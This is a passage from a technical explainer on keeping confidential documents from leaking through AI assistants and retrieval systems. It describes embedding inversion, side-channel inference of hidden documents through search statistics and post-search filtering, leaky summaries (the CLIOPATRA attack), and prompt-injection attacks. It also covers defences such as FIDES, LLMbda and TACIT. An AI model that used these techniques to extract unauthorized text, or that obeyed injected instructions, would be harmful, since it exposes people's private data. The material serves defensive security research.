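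### Attacks that need less, and defenses

Several later attacks need less preparation than vec2text. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares their requirements. ALGEN needs only a small number of leaked embeddings. The attacker trains a text generator on public data using their own embedding model, then learns a linear map from the victim's embeddings to theirs. Zero2Text needs no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings and no training in advance. A general language model generates candidate sentences, and the attacker embeds some of them with the victim's model and uses the results to improve the scoring of the next candidates.

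All the attacks in the comparison require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs, so a company could gain some protection by keeping its embedding model private. Keeping only the model's name secret is a weaker measure. Raelijohn and colleagues show that an outsider can identify which of several known models a search system uses from the documents it returns, at least when it searches a public collection.

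Another defense is to add random noise to each embedding before storing it:

stored embedding = φ(text) + λε

Here φ is the embedding model, ε is random noise and λ sets its strength. The noise must be strong enough to stop the attack without spoiling the search. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a noise level of 0.01 on ten collections of documents. Search quality, on a standard scale from 0 to 1, fell by at most 0.013 and rose slightly on two of the collections. On a collection of Wikipedia passages, the overlap between recovered and original words fell from 0.97 to 0.44, which still leaves the attacker with a good part of the text. According to Feng and colleagues, search remains useful only with small amounts of noise.

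Seputis and Langerak got a similar effect by rounding each number in an embedding to 8 bits. On a collection of arguments, a score for matching word sequences fell from 59 to 19 out of 100, while search quality stayed the same. On a collection of short questions, the score fell only from 36 to 27. They did not retrain the attack on rounded embeddings, so an attacker who did might recover more.

Multiplying every embedding by a secret number gives no protection. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can cancel the number by dividing each embedding by its length.

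In their own proposed defense, a language model writes a set of questions that each document could answer, and the database stores embeddings of ten of those questions instead of an embedding of the document. An attacker who recovers a question learns relatively few of the document's words. The average overlap was 0.27, or 0.34 for an attacker who knew about the defense. Search quality changed by between −0.075 and +0.038.

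Word overlap is a poor measure of how much a text reveals, however. A stored question for the merger memo, such as "When will the company buy Birch?", could share few words with the memo and still reveal its main secret. The questions come from the memo, so they and their embeddings need the memo's label.

None of these defenses justifies giving an embedding more readers than its text has. They are worth having in case someone steals the database, because they reduce how much a thief can recover on average, but a particular sentence in the memo may still be recoverable.

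### Searching only permitted documents

An index is computed from documents, so the index for all three has the label {Ann}. Micheli, Margaritis and Anastasiadis (2015) likewise state that a shared keyword search index keeps documents confidential only if everyone who uses it may search all of them. Ben and Carol can therefore never have direct access to this index. They have to use a search program that has access to everything and returns only what each of them may see.

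Wutschitz and colleagues show when such a program satisfies noninterference. As before, D is the collection of documents, D_U is the part that every member of the group U may read, and f(x, D, U) is the system's answer to the query x. Suppose the system first discards every document outside D_U, and then searches the rest and writes an answer with a model trained only on public data. Its answer depends on the query and on D_U but on nothing else in D, so for some function g,

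f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U)

Now take any two collections D and D′ that agree on what U may read, so that D_U = D′_U. Then

f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U) = g(x, D′_U) = f(x, D′, U)

The function g may involve chance, but the same inputs give the same distribution of answers, as probabilistic noninterference requires. If Ben asks about a restructuring, the merger memo can't change the probability of any answer.

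The proof is short because it assumes that nothing in g depends on the hidden documents. If the company had fine-tuned the language model on all its documents, the weights θ(D) would depend on D, and the system would compute g_θ(D)(x, D_U). Two collections that look the same to Ben could then produce different answers. The same problem could arise if the hidden documents influenced the embedding model, any model that reorders the search results, or saved answers from other users. The definition covers only what the system outputs, so it doesn't rule out a leak through how long the search takes.

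Retrieval also needs only one model for all users, and in tests by Wutschitz and colleagues, a model using retrieval predicted text better than one fine-tuned on the whole collection.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two common ways to restrict the search. Metadata filtering stores a label with each chunk and checks it during the search, while separate namespaces put documents with different labels into different indexes. Separate indexes give stronger protection, but their number can grow quickly. Three people can form seven non-empty reader sets, and twenty can form more than a million. Few of these occur in practice, and Micheli and colleagues reduce the number of indexes further by grouping documents with similar reader sets.

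### Filtering after the search

It is easier to search everything first and then remove what the user may not read. This breaks noninterference, even if the filter never makes a mistake. Suppose Ben asks whether the company plans any layoffs, and the assistant takes the three closest chunks. The closest ones in the whole index are:

| Chunk | Similarity to the question | Can Ben read it? |
|---|---|---|
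| Merger memo, chunk 1 | 0.91 | No |
| Merger memo, chunk 2 | 0.87 | No |
| Handbook, notice periods | 0.74 | Yes |
| Payroll file, severance pay | 0.69 | Yes |
| Handbook, transfers | 0.62 | Yes |

The search returns the first three chunks, and the filter removes the two from the memo. Ben gets one result, but he would get three if the memo didn't exist. The documents he may read are the same in both cases, so the definition requires the same output, but the outputs differ. Ben learns that two hidden chunks are closer to a question about layoffs than anything he can read. He can then ask about each of the eight companies and compare how many results disappear.

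The leak remains even if the assistant shows Ben only a written answer, because an answer based on one chunk will often differ from an answer based on three.

The system leaks information because it cuts the list to three before filtering it. If the search continued until it found three chunks that Ben may read, it would return the notice periods, the severance pay and the transfers, just as a search of his documents alone would. Many systems fetch a larger fixed number of chunks, such as 50, and filter those. Ben then gets fewer than three results only if at least 48 of the 50 are hidden from him. This makes the leak rarer, but a company with a large confidential project could easily have 48 chunks about it.

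Filtering late also leaves little protection if the filter fails, because the search has already fetched the confidential text. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a study by Namboothiri in which systems of this kind exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of basic queries. It also cites an experiment in which access rules inside the database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero in 1,000 queries. The second result is weaker evidence for filtering first than the proof is, since 0.2% of 1,000 is only two queries.

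### Statistics computed over all documents

Filtering first is still not enough if the search uses numbers computed from the whole collection. The oldest example is the weight that keyword search gives to rare words. If n of the N documents in a collection contain a word, its weight is typically

w = log(N / n)

A match on a rare word such as "Birch" then counts for more than a match on "salary". For speed, search systems usually count N and n over all documents, including those that the user is not allowed to read.

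Büttcher and Clarke showed how to exploit this. Ben creates one file containing only the word "Birch" and another containing only a made-up word, then searches for each word. The system correctly shows him only his own files and their scores. If no other document mentions Birch, n is 1 for both words and the scores are equal. If the merger memo mentions it, n is 2 and the weight of "Birch" is lower by log 2. The gap between the two weights is log n, so Ben can calculate how many documents contain "Birch".

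Hiding the scores doesn't prevent this. Ben can create 1,000 files that contain the made-up word, then search for it and "Birch" together. If his Birch file comes first, at most 1,000 files mention Birch, and he can narrow the range by varying how many files he creates. In an example with 11,000 matching files, Büttcher and Clarke used only the order of results to put the number between 10,990 and 11,111. If the system also ranks results for whole phrases, an attacker can start with a phrase from a hidden document and try possible next words until the count is above zero, repeating this to recover the document word by word.

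This attack was theoretical until 2017, when Wang, Grubbs and colleagues carried it out in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*. They found the leak in the search engine Elasticsearch, the database MySQL and five commercial search services. In a controlled experiment on GitHub, they worked out how the search system was divided and placed a file in each of its 191 parts. They estimated that they could then test a million words in every part in about a day, which would be enough to find the missing digits of a credit card number in someone's private files if they already knew the first six and last four.

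In Elasticsearch, Wang and colleagues made the filter part of the query. The search could return only Ben's own documents, as the proof seems to require, but the word counts still covered everyone's documents. In the proof's notation, the system computed g(x, D_U, s(D)), where s(D) stands for the statistics, which can differ between two collections that agree on D_U.

Word weights still matter in systems that use embeddings. According to Mu and colleagues, most systems now combine embedding search with keyword search.

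There are two ways to restore the proof. One is to compute the statistics from D_U alone, as Büttcher and Clarke did in their own search engine. This made searches 54% to 74% slower for a user who could read every file, but 18% to 36% faster for a user who could read only a tenth of them, because the engine had fewer files to score. Wang and colleagues suggest instead taking the word counts from a public collection of text, so that the weights don't depend on the contents of the company's documents.

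Embedding search can also depend on statistics computed from hidden chunks. To avoid comparing a question with every chunk, many indexes sort embeddings into clusters and search only the cluster whose center is closest to the question. The center is the average of all embeddings in the cluster, including those of chunks the user may not read. Suppose each embedding is a single number and Ben may read four chunks, at 2, 4, 8 and 10. The index groups 2 and 4 into a cluster centered at 3, and 8 and 10 into a cluster centered at 9. Ben's question is at 5.8, which is closer to 3 than to 9, so the index searches the first cluster and returns the chunk at 4.

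Adding a chunk of the merger memo at 7 puts it in the second cluster and moves that cluster's center to (7 + 8 + 10) / 3 ≈ 8.33. Ben's question is now closer to the second center, so the index searches that cluster, skips the hidden chunk and returns the one at 8. The memo has changed Ben's result even though the filter worked correctly. This violates noninterference, although the leak would be much harder to exploit than word counts in a large index, where one chunk moves a center only slightly.

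The same reasoning applies to other structures an index learns from its contents. Some indexes link each embedding to its neighbors and search by following the links. Ben's search can pass through hidden chunks, so they can affect which chunks it reaches. Indexes that compress embeddings often fit the compression to the whole collection, so a hidden document can slightly change the stored embedding of a public one.

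A company can avoid these leaks by building a separate index for each reader set, or by choosing the cluster centers and the compression from public data. It can also compare the question with every permitted chunk, which is slower but makes each chunk's similarity to the question independent of the rest of the collection.

### Permissions that change after indexing

The proof also assumes that the search uses current labels. Wutschitz and colleagues explicitly assume that changes take effect everywhere at once, but real indexes often copy permissions on a schedule. If Ann removes Ben's access to the payroll file at 9 a.m. and the index updates its labels at midnight, Ben can search the file for another 15 hours.

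Storing a label with every chunk makes updates slow because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, a policy change affects every chunk. If a payroll file has 400 chunks, a user whose access is changing may be able to find only some of them while the update runs. It is safer to process removals of access before grants, since a user who gains access late is only inconvenienced.

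Another solution is to store only the document's ID with each chunk and look up the label during the search. Büttcher and Clarke kept the permissions of all files in memory, at 32 bytes per file, and worked out at the start of each search which files the user could read. In 2005 they considered this memory use a problem for a few million files, but ten million would need 320 megabytes, which is little for a server today.

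A system can also combine the two methods by filtering on stored labels during the search and then checking the few remaining results against current access lists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* does this in its main example. If the second check removes a result, the system should search for a replacement, because a missing result would reveal that a hidden document exists, as in Ben's question about layoffs.

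Deletion can lag in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that search systems often only mark a document as deleted and remove it later. Until then, its words still count in the statistics, so even after the company deleted the memo, Ben could detect that it mentioned Birch. An attacker could also recover some of the memo's text from its embeddings, so the company has to remove those from the index and any backups.

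## Summaries and other model outputs: joining the labels of the context

Suppose Ann asks the assistant a question, and the search returns only chunks she is allowed to read, some from the payroll file and some from the merger memo. The model's answer needs its own label, because Ann might forward it, save it in a shared folder or ask the assistant to email it to someone.

### Why every input counts

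In an ordinary program, a taint tracker can follow which inputs each result depends on. After `total := salary + bonus`, for example, `total` gets only the labels of `salary` and `bonus`. But a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, computes each token of its answer from all the tokens before it, giving each earlier token a weight that may be tiny but is never exactly zero. A tracker that followed this arithmetic would mark every word of the answer with the labels of all the documents in the context, even those irrelevant to the question.

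Comparing the answer with its sources doesn't help either. Suppose the memo reveals that the company will close one of its offices after the merger, and Ann asks how to renew the lease there. The assistant might advise her to take the shortest term available. This advice needn't share a phrase with the memo, but someone who knows that the company usually signs for ten years could guess that the office will close.

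The safe rule is therefore to give the answer the join of all the labels in the context. If the context consists of the texts m₁ to mₙ,

ℓ(answer) = ℓ(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(mₙ)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which an assistant works through Alex's inbox. One email is from Priya and contains sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet. Any reply the assistant writes after reading both has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the assistant could send him the reply.

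The context also contains the user's own messages, which are easy to mislabel. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels them as public by default. But if Ann types "How will buying Birch affect the holiday rules?", her question reveals the main secret in the memo, so it should have the memo's label, {Ann, Carol}.

### A conversation in five turns

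Under this rule, label creep sets in as a conversation goes on. Here is one of Ann's conversations:

| Turn | Ann's request | What the assistant reads | Who may read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain the holiday rules | Handbook | Ann, Ben, Carol |
| 2 | List the staff who are owed holiday pay | Payroll file | Ann, Ben |
| 3 | Put the first answer in simpler words | Nothing new | Ann, Ben |
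| 4 | Say when the merger closes | Merger memo | Ann |
| 5 | Draft a note to all staff about holidays | Handbook | Ann |

The first answer keeps its label, so Ann can still forward it to everyone. The third answer contains the same information, but Carol is not allowed to read it because the payroll data was in the context when the model wrote it. The order of the requests also matters. If Ann had asked for the staff note at the start, all three people could have read it.

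After the fourth turn, every answer has the label {Ann}, whatever it is about. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this outcome label explosion. Ann can reset the label by starting a new conversation, unless the assistant carries notes between conversations. A note saved after the fourth turn would bring the label {Ann} into every conversation that loads it.

The staff note gets its seemingly absurd label because a model that has just read the memo might advise staff to take their holidays before March, and an automatic check would have trouble recognizing that advice as a leak. Some researchers try to drop the labels of inputs that did not affect the output, while the systems described below keep the full join and reduce what goes into the context.

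### What summaries reveal

If summarizing a document removed its secrets, the summary's label could allow more readers than the source's. Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024) tested this in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, using hospital records and refugee court cases. They filled anonymized documents with invented names, ages and places, and asked models for summaries without personal details. They also fine-tuned some models on examples of such summaries. The share of summaries that leaked details was 66 percentage points lower for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B than for DeepSeek-Chat, which had only an instruction and some examples in its prompt. DeepSeek-Chat must therefore have leaked details in at least about two-thirds of its summaries. Summaries by two doctors protected patients much better than the models' summaries did.

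Names and places are the easy part, because software can search for them. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, measured which facts a reader could still infer. They collected 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, and listed 8,053 facts that follow from them. They also wrote 187 confidentiality policies and marked the facts that each policy protects. Eleven models then redacted the texts, and one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, also judged which facts a reader could still infer. The ranges below cover all eleven:

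| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Harmless facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words and phrases | 36–52% | 73–85% |
| Rewriting the text once | 47–72% | 49–75% |
| Rewriting it twice | 57–81% | 38–65% |

GPT-5-mini removed the largest share of sensitive facts, but it still left about one in five and destroyed more than 60% of the harmless ones. In two checks, the judging model made errors in only 1% to 3% of cases, too few to explain these results. Models that removed more sensitive facts in this test generally removed more of everything else too. The redacting models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

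Removing names and rephrasing a text can leave a secret in place when the secret is what the text is about. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested this on 20 texts that identify someone by circumstances, such as "a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor". A judging model could still identify the person or organization in 19 of the 20 texts after software had removed the names, and in all 20 after a model had also rephrased the texts. The sample is very small, but it is hard to see how a useful paraphrase of that example could have left out the relationship.

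An attacker can exploit personal information that remains in summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack on Clio, a system that summarizes users' chats with an AI model and groups the summaries by topic. Clio instructs the summarizing model to leave out personal information, but ages, genders, symptoms and diseases still appeared in the summaries. By adding their own chats to the system, the attackers recovered private information from 39% of the chats they targeted.

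Summarizing therefore doesn't count as declassification. If Ann wants Ben to have a summary of the page about the merger and salaries, someone still has to check the summary first, even if the assistant was told to leave the merger out.

### FIDES: keeping documents out of the conversation

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies the join rule in full but keeps restricted documents out of the conversation that the rule covers. A FIDES agent has a planner, which uses a language model to choose each step, and tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file or sending an email. Each message and tool result has a confidentiality label and an integrity label. When a tool returns something more restricted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner's model only the variable's name.

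Suppose Ann asks for a page about the merger and salaries in her private folder, followed by an email to all staff about holidays:

1. The planner requests the payroll file and the memo. Both have fewer readers than the conversation, so FIDES stores them as `#payroll` and `#memo`.
2. The planner sends the two variable names and an instruction to a separate, quarantined model, which has no tools. This model reads both files and writes the page.
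3. FIDES stores the page as `#page` and gives it the label {Ann}, the join of the labels of everything that went into it.
4. The planner asks to save `#page` in Ann's folder. Before the tool runs, a policy check confirms that everyone with access to the folder may read the page.
5. The planner reads the handbook directly and emails the staff note. The conversation still has the label {Ann, Ben, Carol}, so the email passes the check.

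If the planner tried to email `#page` to Ben, the check would stop it. Another policy uses the integrity labels to allow actions with serious consequences only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take them.

This works as long as the planner can do its job without knowing what the variables contain. Suppose Ann wants a meeting with the lawyers only if the memo sets a closing date. The planner then has to learn something about the memo. It can inspect the variable, which puts the whole memo into the conversation and restricts everything afterwards. Or it can ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer and inspect only that. FIDES can enforce the form of the answer by constrained decoding, which lets a model choose only tokens that fit a given format. Even a model that follows malicious instructions in the memo can then return only yes or no. FIDES adds the answer's type to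 its label, so a policy can restrict a yes or no less than free text.

### How much an answer can carry

An answer with n possible values can leak at most log₂ n bits, by both the average measure and Smith's. A yes or no carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the quarantined model can also report an error, the three possible outcomes raise the limit to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A choice from the list of eight companies carries the full 3 bits needed to identify the company in the memo.

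For free text, suppose the model has a vocabulary of V tokens and writes an answer of L tokens. There are V^L possible answers, so the limit is

log₂(V^L) = L × log₂ V

A 200-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry at most 200 × 16.6 ≈ 3,320 bits. A salary below about a million, in whole dollars, takes 20 bits, so one such answer has room for 166 salaries, while it takes 20 yes-or-no answers to reveal one. Sensible prose carries far less, but a model under an attacker's influence could write less sensible text that carries more.

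The number of bits doesn't measure how much a secret matters. The answer to "Is the merger going ahead?" is one bit, but it may be the most valuable fact in the company. A policy that lets one-bit answers through therefore still declassifies information, within a size limit.

### What FIDES guarantees, and what it costs

Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy. This property requires that any sequence of steps the agent might carry out has the same effects visible to an outsider when applied to two sets of data that differ only in their confidential parts. It rules out copying a secret into an email, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from their order, because the property doesn't cover the agent's choice of steps. They considered full noninterference too restrictive, since it would essentially forbid an agent that has read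 anything secret from calling any tool with publicly visible effects.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated environments, with attacks that hide malicious instructions in the data. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
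| Ordinary, without policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. The checks stopped every attack on both agents, apart from cases that Costa and colleagues set aside because the benchmark misjudged them or the policies allowed them. The checks also reduced the number of tasks completed. FIDES recovered part of that loss, but it completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some failures were intended, such as on a banking task that required the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. Others happened because GPT-4o mixed up variable names. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons better, FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent with checks grew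 from 8% to 16%.

These figures provide little evidence about confidential documents, because in the tests FIDES hid data in variables only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential, and Costa and colleagues left out constrained decoding. We don't yet know how many office tasks an agent can complete when the payroll file and the memo stay hidden from its planner.

On May 20, 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the confidentiality labels in FIDES are public, private and user identity. The payroll file, the memo and Ann's page about them would all be private, so the labels can keep the page off a public website but can't distinguish Ben from Carol. The framework treats the output of a tool without a label as trusted and public,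 which is the permissive default. It also hides untrusted content from the main model by default, but private content from a trusted source goes straight into the conversation, which then stays private for the rest of the run.

Microsoft's other prototypes do support reader sets. In one, before the agent posts to a Teams channel, a policy checks whether all the channel's members may read the message. The policy skips this check if the agent has seen only trusted data. In that case, an outsider can't trigger a leak with malicious instructions, but the agent can still cause one by mistake. For example, if Ann's assistant has read only trusted company files, the policy lets it post the merger page to a channel that includes Ben.

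### The LLMbda theorem

The LLMbda calculus, the small language for AI agents by Garby and colleagues, covers leaks through the agent's choices, which FIDES leaves out. A program in this language can hold a conversation with a model, clear the conversation, or copy it for a side task and discard the copy afterwards. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything the program has sent. The model's reply gets the same label, and if the reply is code, the code runs under that label. A developer can build a quarantined model like the one in FIDES by copying the conversation, clearing the copy and asking the question there.

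The language also prevents leaks like the Birch notice. A program that branches on the memo's contents may not write to a conversation with readers who aren't allowed to read the memo. A run that tries to is stopped. But the stop is itself a clue that the memo mentions Birch, because the run would otherwise have continued. The theorem therefore has to allow for runs that don't finish.

Take two starting points that look the same to Ben, such as the company's files with and without the memo. Let μ(q) be the probability that the run with the memo finishes with the result q, as far as Ben can see it, and let ν(q) be the same probability without the memo. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the rest is the chance that the run doesn't finish. The theorem states that some function ω satisfies

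μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, with Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

For example, suppose Ben asks whether to expect a restructuring. With the memo, the assistant answers yes with probability 0.30 and no with probability 0.60, and otherwise stops. Without the memo, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.70. The theorem allows this, because ω can be 0.30 for yes and 0.70 for no. It would not allow probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 with the memo, because ω would then have to be at least 0.40 for yes and 0.70 for no, which adds up to 1.10, which is more than 1.

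If every run finishes, μ and ν must be equal, which is probabilistic noninterference. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing, which is 0.05 in the permitted example.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs that skips every computation that depends on data Ben isn't allowed to see and puts an empty value in its place. This method never uses the memo, so it gives the same distribution ω for both starting points. Skipping a step can't stop a run from finishing, so each result that Ben can see is at least as likely as in a normal run, and ω is therefore at least as large as both μ and ν.

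The proof assumes nothing about how well the model behaves, so it holds even if an attacker controls every reply. It does assume that sources are labelled correctly, that the tools that send data out are checked, and that each reply depends only on the current conversation. A provider that reused text from Ann's session in Ben's would break the guarantee. The proof also treats all data sources and tools as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation because real ones are outside it. The theorem covers only the results of a run, not how long it takes.

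Real agents need exceptions, and for integrity the language provides endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't leak secrets. No similar guarantee exists for a step that adds readers to a confidential text, since that step is meant to release information.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent in the language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. It completed 65% to 75% of the tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policy checks on. Two of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file. As with FIDES, the test mainly covered malicious instructions rather than summaries that reveal too much.

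### Checking the code before it runs

FIDES and the LLMbda calculus compute labels while the agent works, and may stop it halfway through a task. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, check the agent's code in advance. In their system, TACIT, the agent's model doesn't call tools directly but writes short programs in the language Scala. Confidential files reach these programs in a wrapper called `Classified`, much like Sesame's containers. A program can apply a function to the contents only if the compiler can establish that the function has no way to write a file, use the network or affect anything else outside itself:

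```
val memo = readClassified("merger-memo.txt")
memo.map(text => text.length)        // accepted
memo.map(text => file.write(text))   // rejected
```

The accepted line puts the memo's length in a new `Classified` wrapper, so the program can't branch on it either. To summarize the memo, the program passes it to a separate, trusted model, which also returns its answer in a wrapper. When the program prints the summary, Ann sees the text on her screen, but the agent's model receives only `Classified(****)`. The memo never enters the agent's conversation, so it adds nothing to the conversation's label.

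Checking the program before it runs also avoids the clue about the memo that stopping it partway could give. The agent's model writes the program without having seen the memo, so a rejection by the compiler reveals nothing about the memo's contents. Running time can still reveal something, since a program could take longer if the memo mentions Birch. Odersky and colleagues don't try to prevent this.

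The evaluation covered 131 trials with each of two models. In 120 of these, an attacker had planted instructions in the data, and in the other 11 the user asked for secrets directly or under false pretenses. With the wrappers, no secret appeared in any output. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, mostly when the user asked. Claude still completed 99% of the legitimate tasks with the wrappers, and MiniMax completed 90%.

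In these tests, a file was either classified or not. Ann's page about the merger and salaries would be classified, like both of its sources, but the wrapper wouldn't show that Ben may read one source and Carol the other. A binary label is enough when Ann is the only user, but a system for all three would still need reader sets.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) combines checks before a program runs with labels at run time. The agent writes programs in Haskell, and a type checker rejects any program that uses operations outside the permitted set. The labels come from LIO, an existing Haskell library that gives each computation a current label, which becomes more restrictive as the computation reads data. A program can hand part of its work to a subagent. The subagent's reading doesn't affect the main program's label, and its result comes back in a sealed,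 labeled value. Unlike the quarantined model in FIDES, the subagent may use tools, because the label checks apply to it as well. A subagent could therefore read the payroll file and the memo and save the page in Ann's folder itself, while the main conversation remains open to all three employees.

Zhou and colleagues tested this design under unusually harsh conditions. Whenever a subagent received data containing an attacker's instructions, they removed its real task, so it had only the attacker's text to follow. All 735 attacks failed against each of four models with the policies on, while 114 to 310 succeeded with them off, depending on the model. Enforcement also blocked legitimate work, reducing the number of tasks the agents completed by 33% to 44%.

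## Dropping the labels of inputs that did not affect the output

Ann's holiday note to all staff got the label {Ann}, although the model needed only the handbook to write it. Siddiqui and colleagues propose keeping only the labels of the documents that influenced the answer. If the model would have written nearly the same note without the payroll file and the memo, the system can drop their labels, and Ann can send the note to everyone.

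Any method that drops labels has to identify which documents influenced the answer, and it will sometimes be wrong. Some methods then regenerate the answer without the dropped documents, so a mistake makes the answer worse but doesn't leak confidential data from those documents. Others only estimate the influence and keep the original answer, so a wrong estimate can leak confidential data.

### λ-similar labels

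Suppose the model receives a request x and a set of documents C, and writes a draft y. The usual label for y is the join of all the labels in C. For any label L′ that is no more restrictive than this join, let C_L′ be the documents whose own labels are at or below L′:

C_L′ = {c ∈ C : ℓ(c) ⊑ L′}

For reader sets, these are the documents that everyone in L′ may read. Siddiqui and colleagues call L′ λ-similar to the full label if

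U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C_L′) ≤ λ

Here U measures how well the model predicts the draft from the documents it has, and λ is the largest loss that the system accepts. For U they use perplexity with a minus sign. If the model gives the n tokens of the draft the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A label is acceptable if removing the more restricted documents raises the perplexity of the draft by at most λ. Perplexity is 1 when the model is certain of every token, and 2 when it is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

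The search starts at the join of the whole context and tries the labels just below it. When a label passes the test, the search goes on to more permissive ones. When a label fails, the search skips everything below it. Here are two of Ann's requests with invented perplexities and λ = 0.2, the value that Siddiqui and colleagues used in one of their experiments:

| Label | Documents the model keeps | Perplexity of the staff note | Perplexity of the page on the merger and salaries |
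|---|---|---|---|
| {Ann} | All three | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| {Ann, Ben} | Handbook, payroll file | 1.55 | 4.20 |
| {Ann, Carol} | Handbook, merger memo | 1.50 | 3.70 |
| {Ann, Ben, Carol} | Handbook | 1.55 | Not tried |

The staff note passes every test, so its label becomes {Ann, Ben, Carol}. The page on the merger and salaries fails both tests in the middle rows, so the search stops there and the page keeps the label {Ann}.

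A request can have more than one best label. If the payroll file and the memo both give the merger's closing date, an answer about the date could be labeled {Ann, Ben} or {Ann, Carol}, and the application has to pick one. The search finds all the best labels if extra documents never make a draft harder to predict. But irrelevant text in the context can make real models worse at a task, so in practice the search may miss some.

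### Writing the answer again

Suppose the staff note in the table advises people to take their holidays before March, because the model had read in the memo that the merger closes then. The note is 200 tokens long, and "March" is the only token that depends on the memo. With the memo in the context, the model gave this token a probability of 0.5, and without it 0.001. The loss of the memo multiplies the perplexity by

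(0.5 / 0.001)^(1/200) = 500^(1/200) ≈ 1.03

This is the whole difference between 1.50 and 1.55 in the table. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so one revealing word in a long text barely changes it. The search therefore labels a note containing the secret as readable by Ben.

The draft must therefore never leave the system. Siddiqui and colleagues wrap the search in four steps:

1. The model writes a draft from all the documents.
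2. The search finds the acceptable labels for the draft.
3. The application picks one of these labels, and the model writes a new answer from only the documents at or below it.
4. The system returns the new answer with that label and discards the draft.

In the example, the model writes the second note using only the handbook. The note might still mention March by chance, but the memo can't make that more likely.

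The request x can also contain confidential information, but the definition above labels only the documents, and the model receives x both times. If Ann asks how buying Birch will affect the holiday rules, the second answer can mention Birch even if every confidential document has been removed. A system can prevent this by treating her question as one more labeled document, as Siddiqui and colleagues already do with earlier answers in the conversation.

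### Results on three datasets

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search with two Llama 2 models, which had 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, on three datasets:

- The first has 128 documents with invented people's social security numbers and dates of birth. Each of its 64 questions comes with 14 documents, and each document has its own label, which gives about 16,000 possible combinations. The search found exactly the right set of labels for 86% of the questions with either model. When the researchers instead asked the models which documents they had used, the answers were exactly right only 2% of the time for the smaller model and 13% for the larger.
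- The second has 240 pairs of news articles, one trustworthy and one not, and 3,465 questions. The search found the right label for 75% of the questions with the smaller model and 73% with the larger. This fell to 64% when an ordinary search engine had to find the articles first.
- The third has 40 handwritten conversations with an agent that searches the web, email or a calendar. In 20 of them, the join of all the labels is stricter than necessary. The search found a more permissive label in 17 of these 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger.

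For the news articles, the join was too strict on 647 of the questions, and the smaller model corrected 57% of these. But about 23% of the more permissive labels it proposed left out a source that the answer needed. All of those labels would have been wrong if the system had released the drafts instead of the second answers.

The new answers were about as good as the drafts when a more permissive label was possible. In the other agent conversations, where the answer needed the restricted source, the score for overlap with the reference answer fell by more than 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale.

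These results have some limits. On the first two datasets, the researchers gave the search the correct answer instead of the model's draft, which makes the task easier. The best value of λ also varied a lot between datasets, so a company would have to tune it on its own documents. The labels in the news and agent tests recorded trust, not who may read the data.

### What the choice of label reveals

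Siddiqui and colleagues write that mistakes in the search don't affect safety, even if an attacker has planted malicious documents. The system ensures that the returned answer depends only on documents at or below its label, without relying on the model to behave well. This holds for the answer's text once the label is fixed, but the system picks the label based on the draft, which depends on every document.

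Suppose Ann has told her assistant to post its answers in a channel that she shares with Ben and Carol whenever the label allows it. She asks whether staff can take holidays in March, and the context contains the handbook and the memo. The handbook allows holidays in any month. There are two cases:

- The memo bans holidays in March because the merger closes then. The draft says no, which the model would be very unlikely to write from the handbook alone. The label stays {Ann, Carol}, and nothing appears in the channel.
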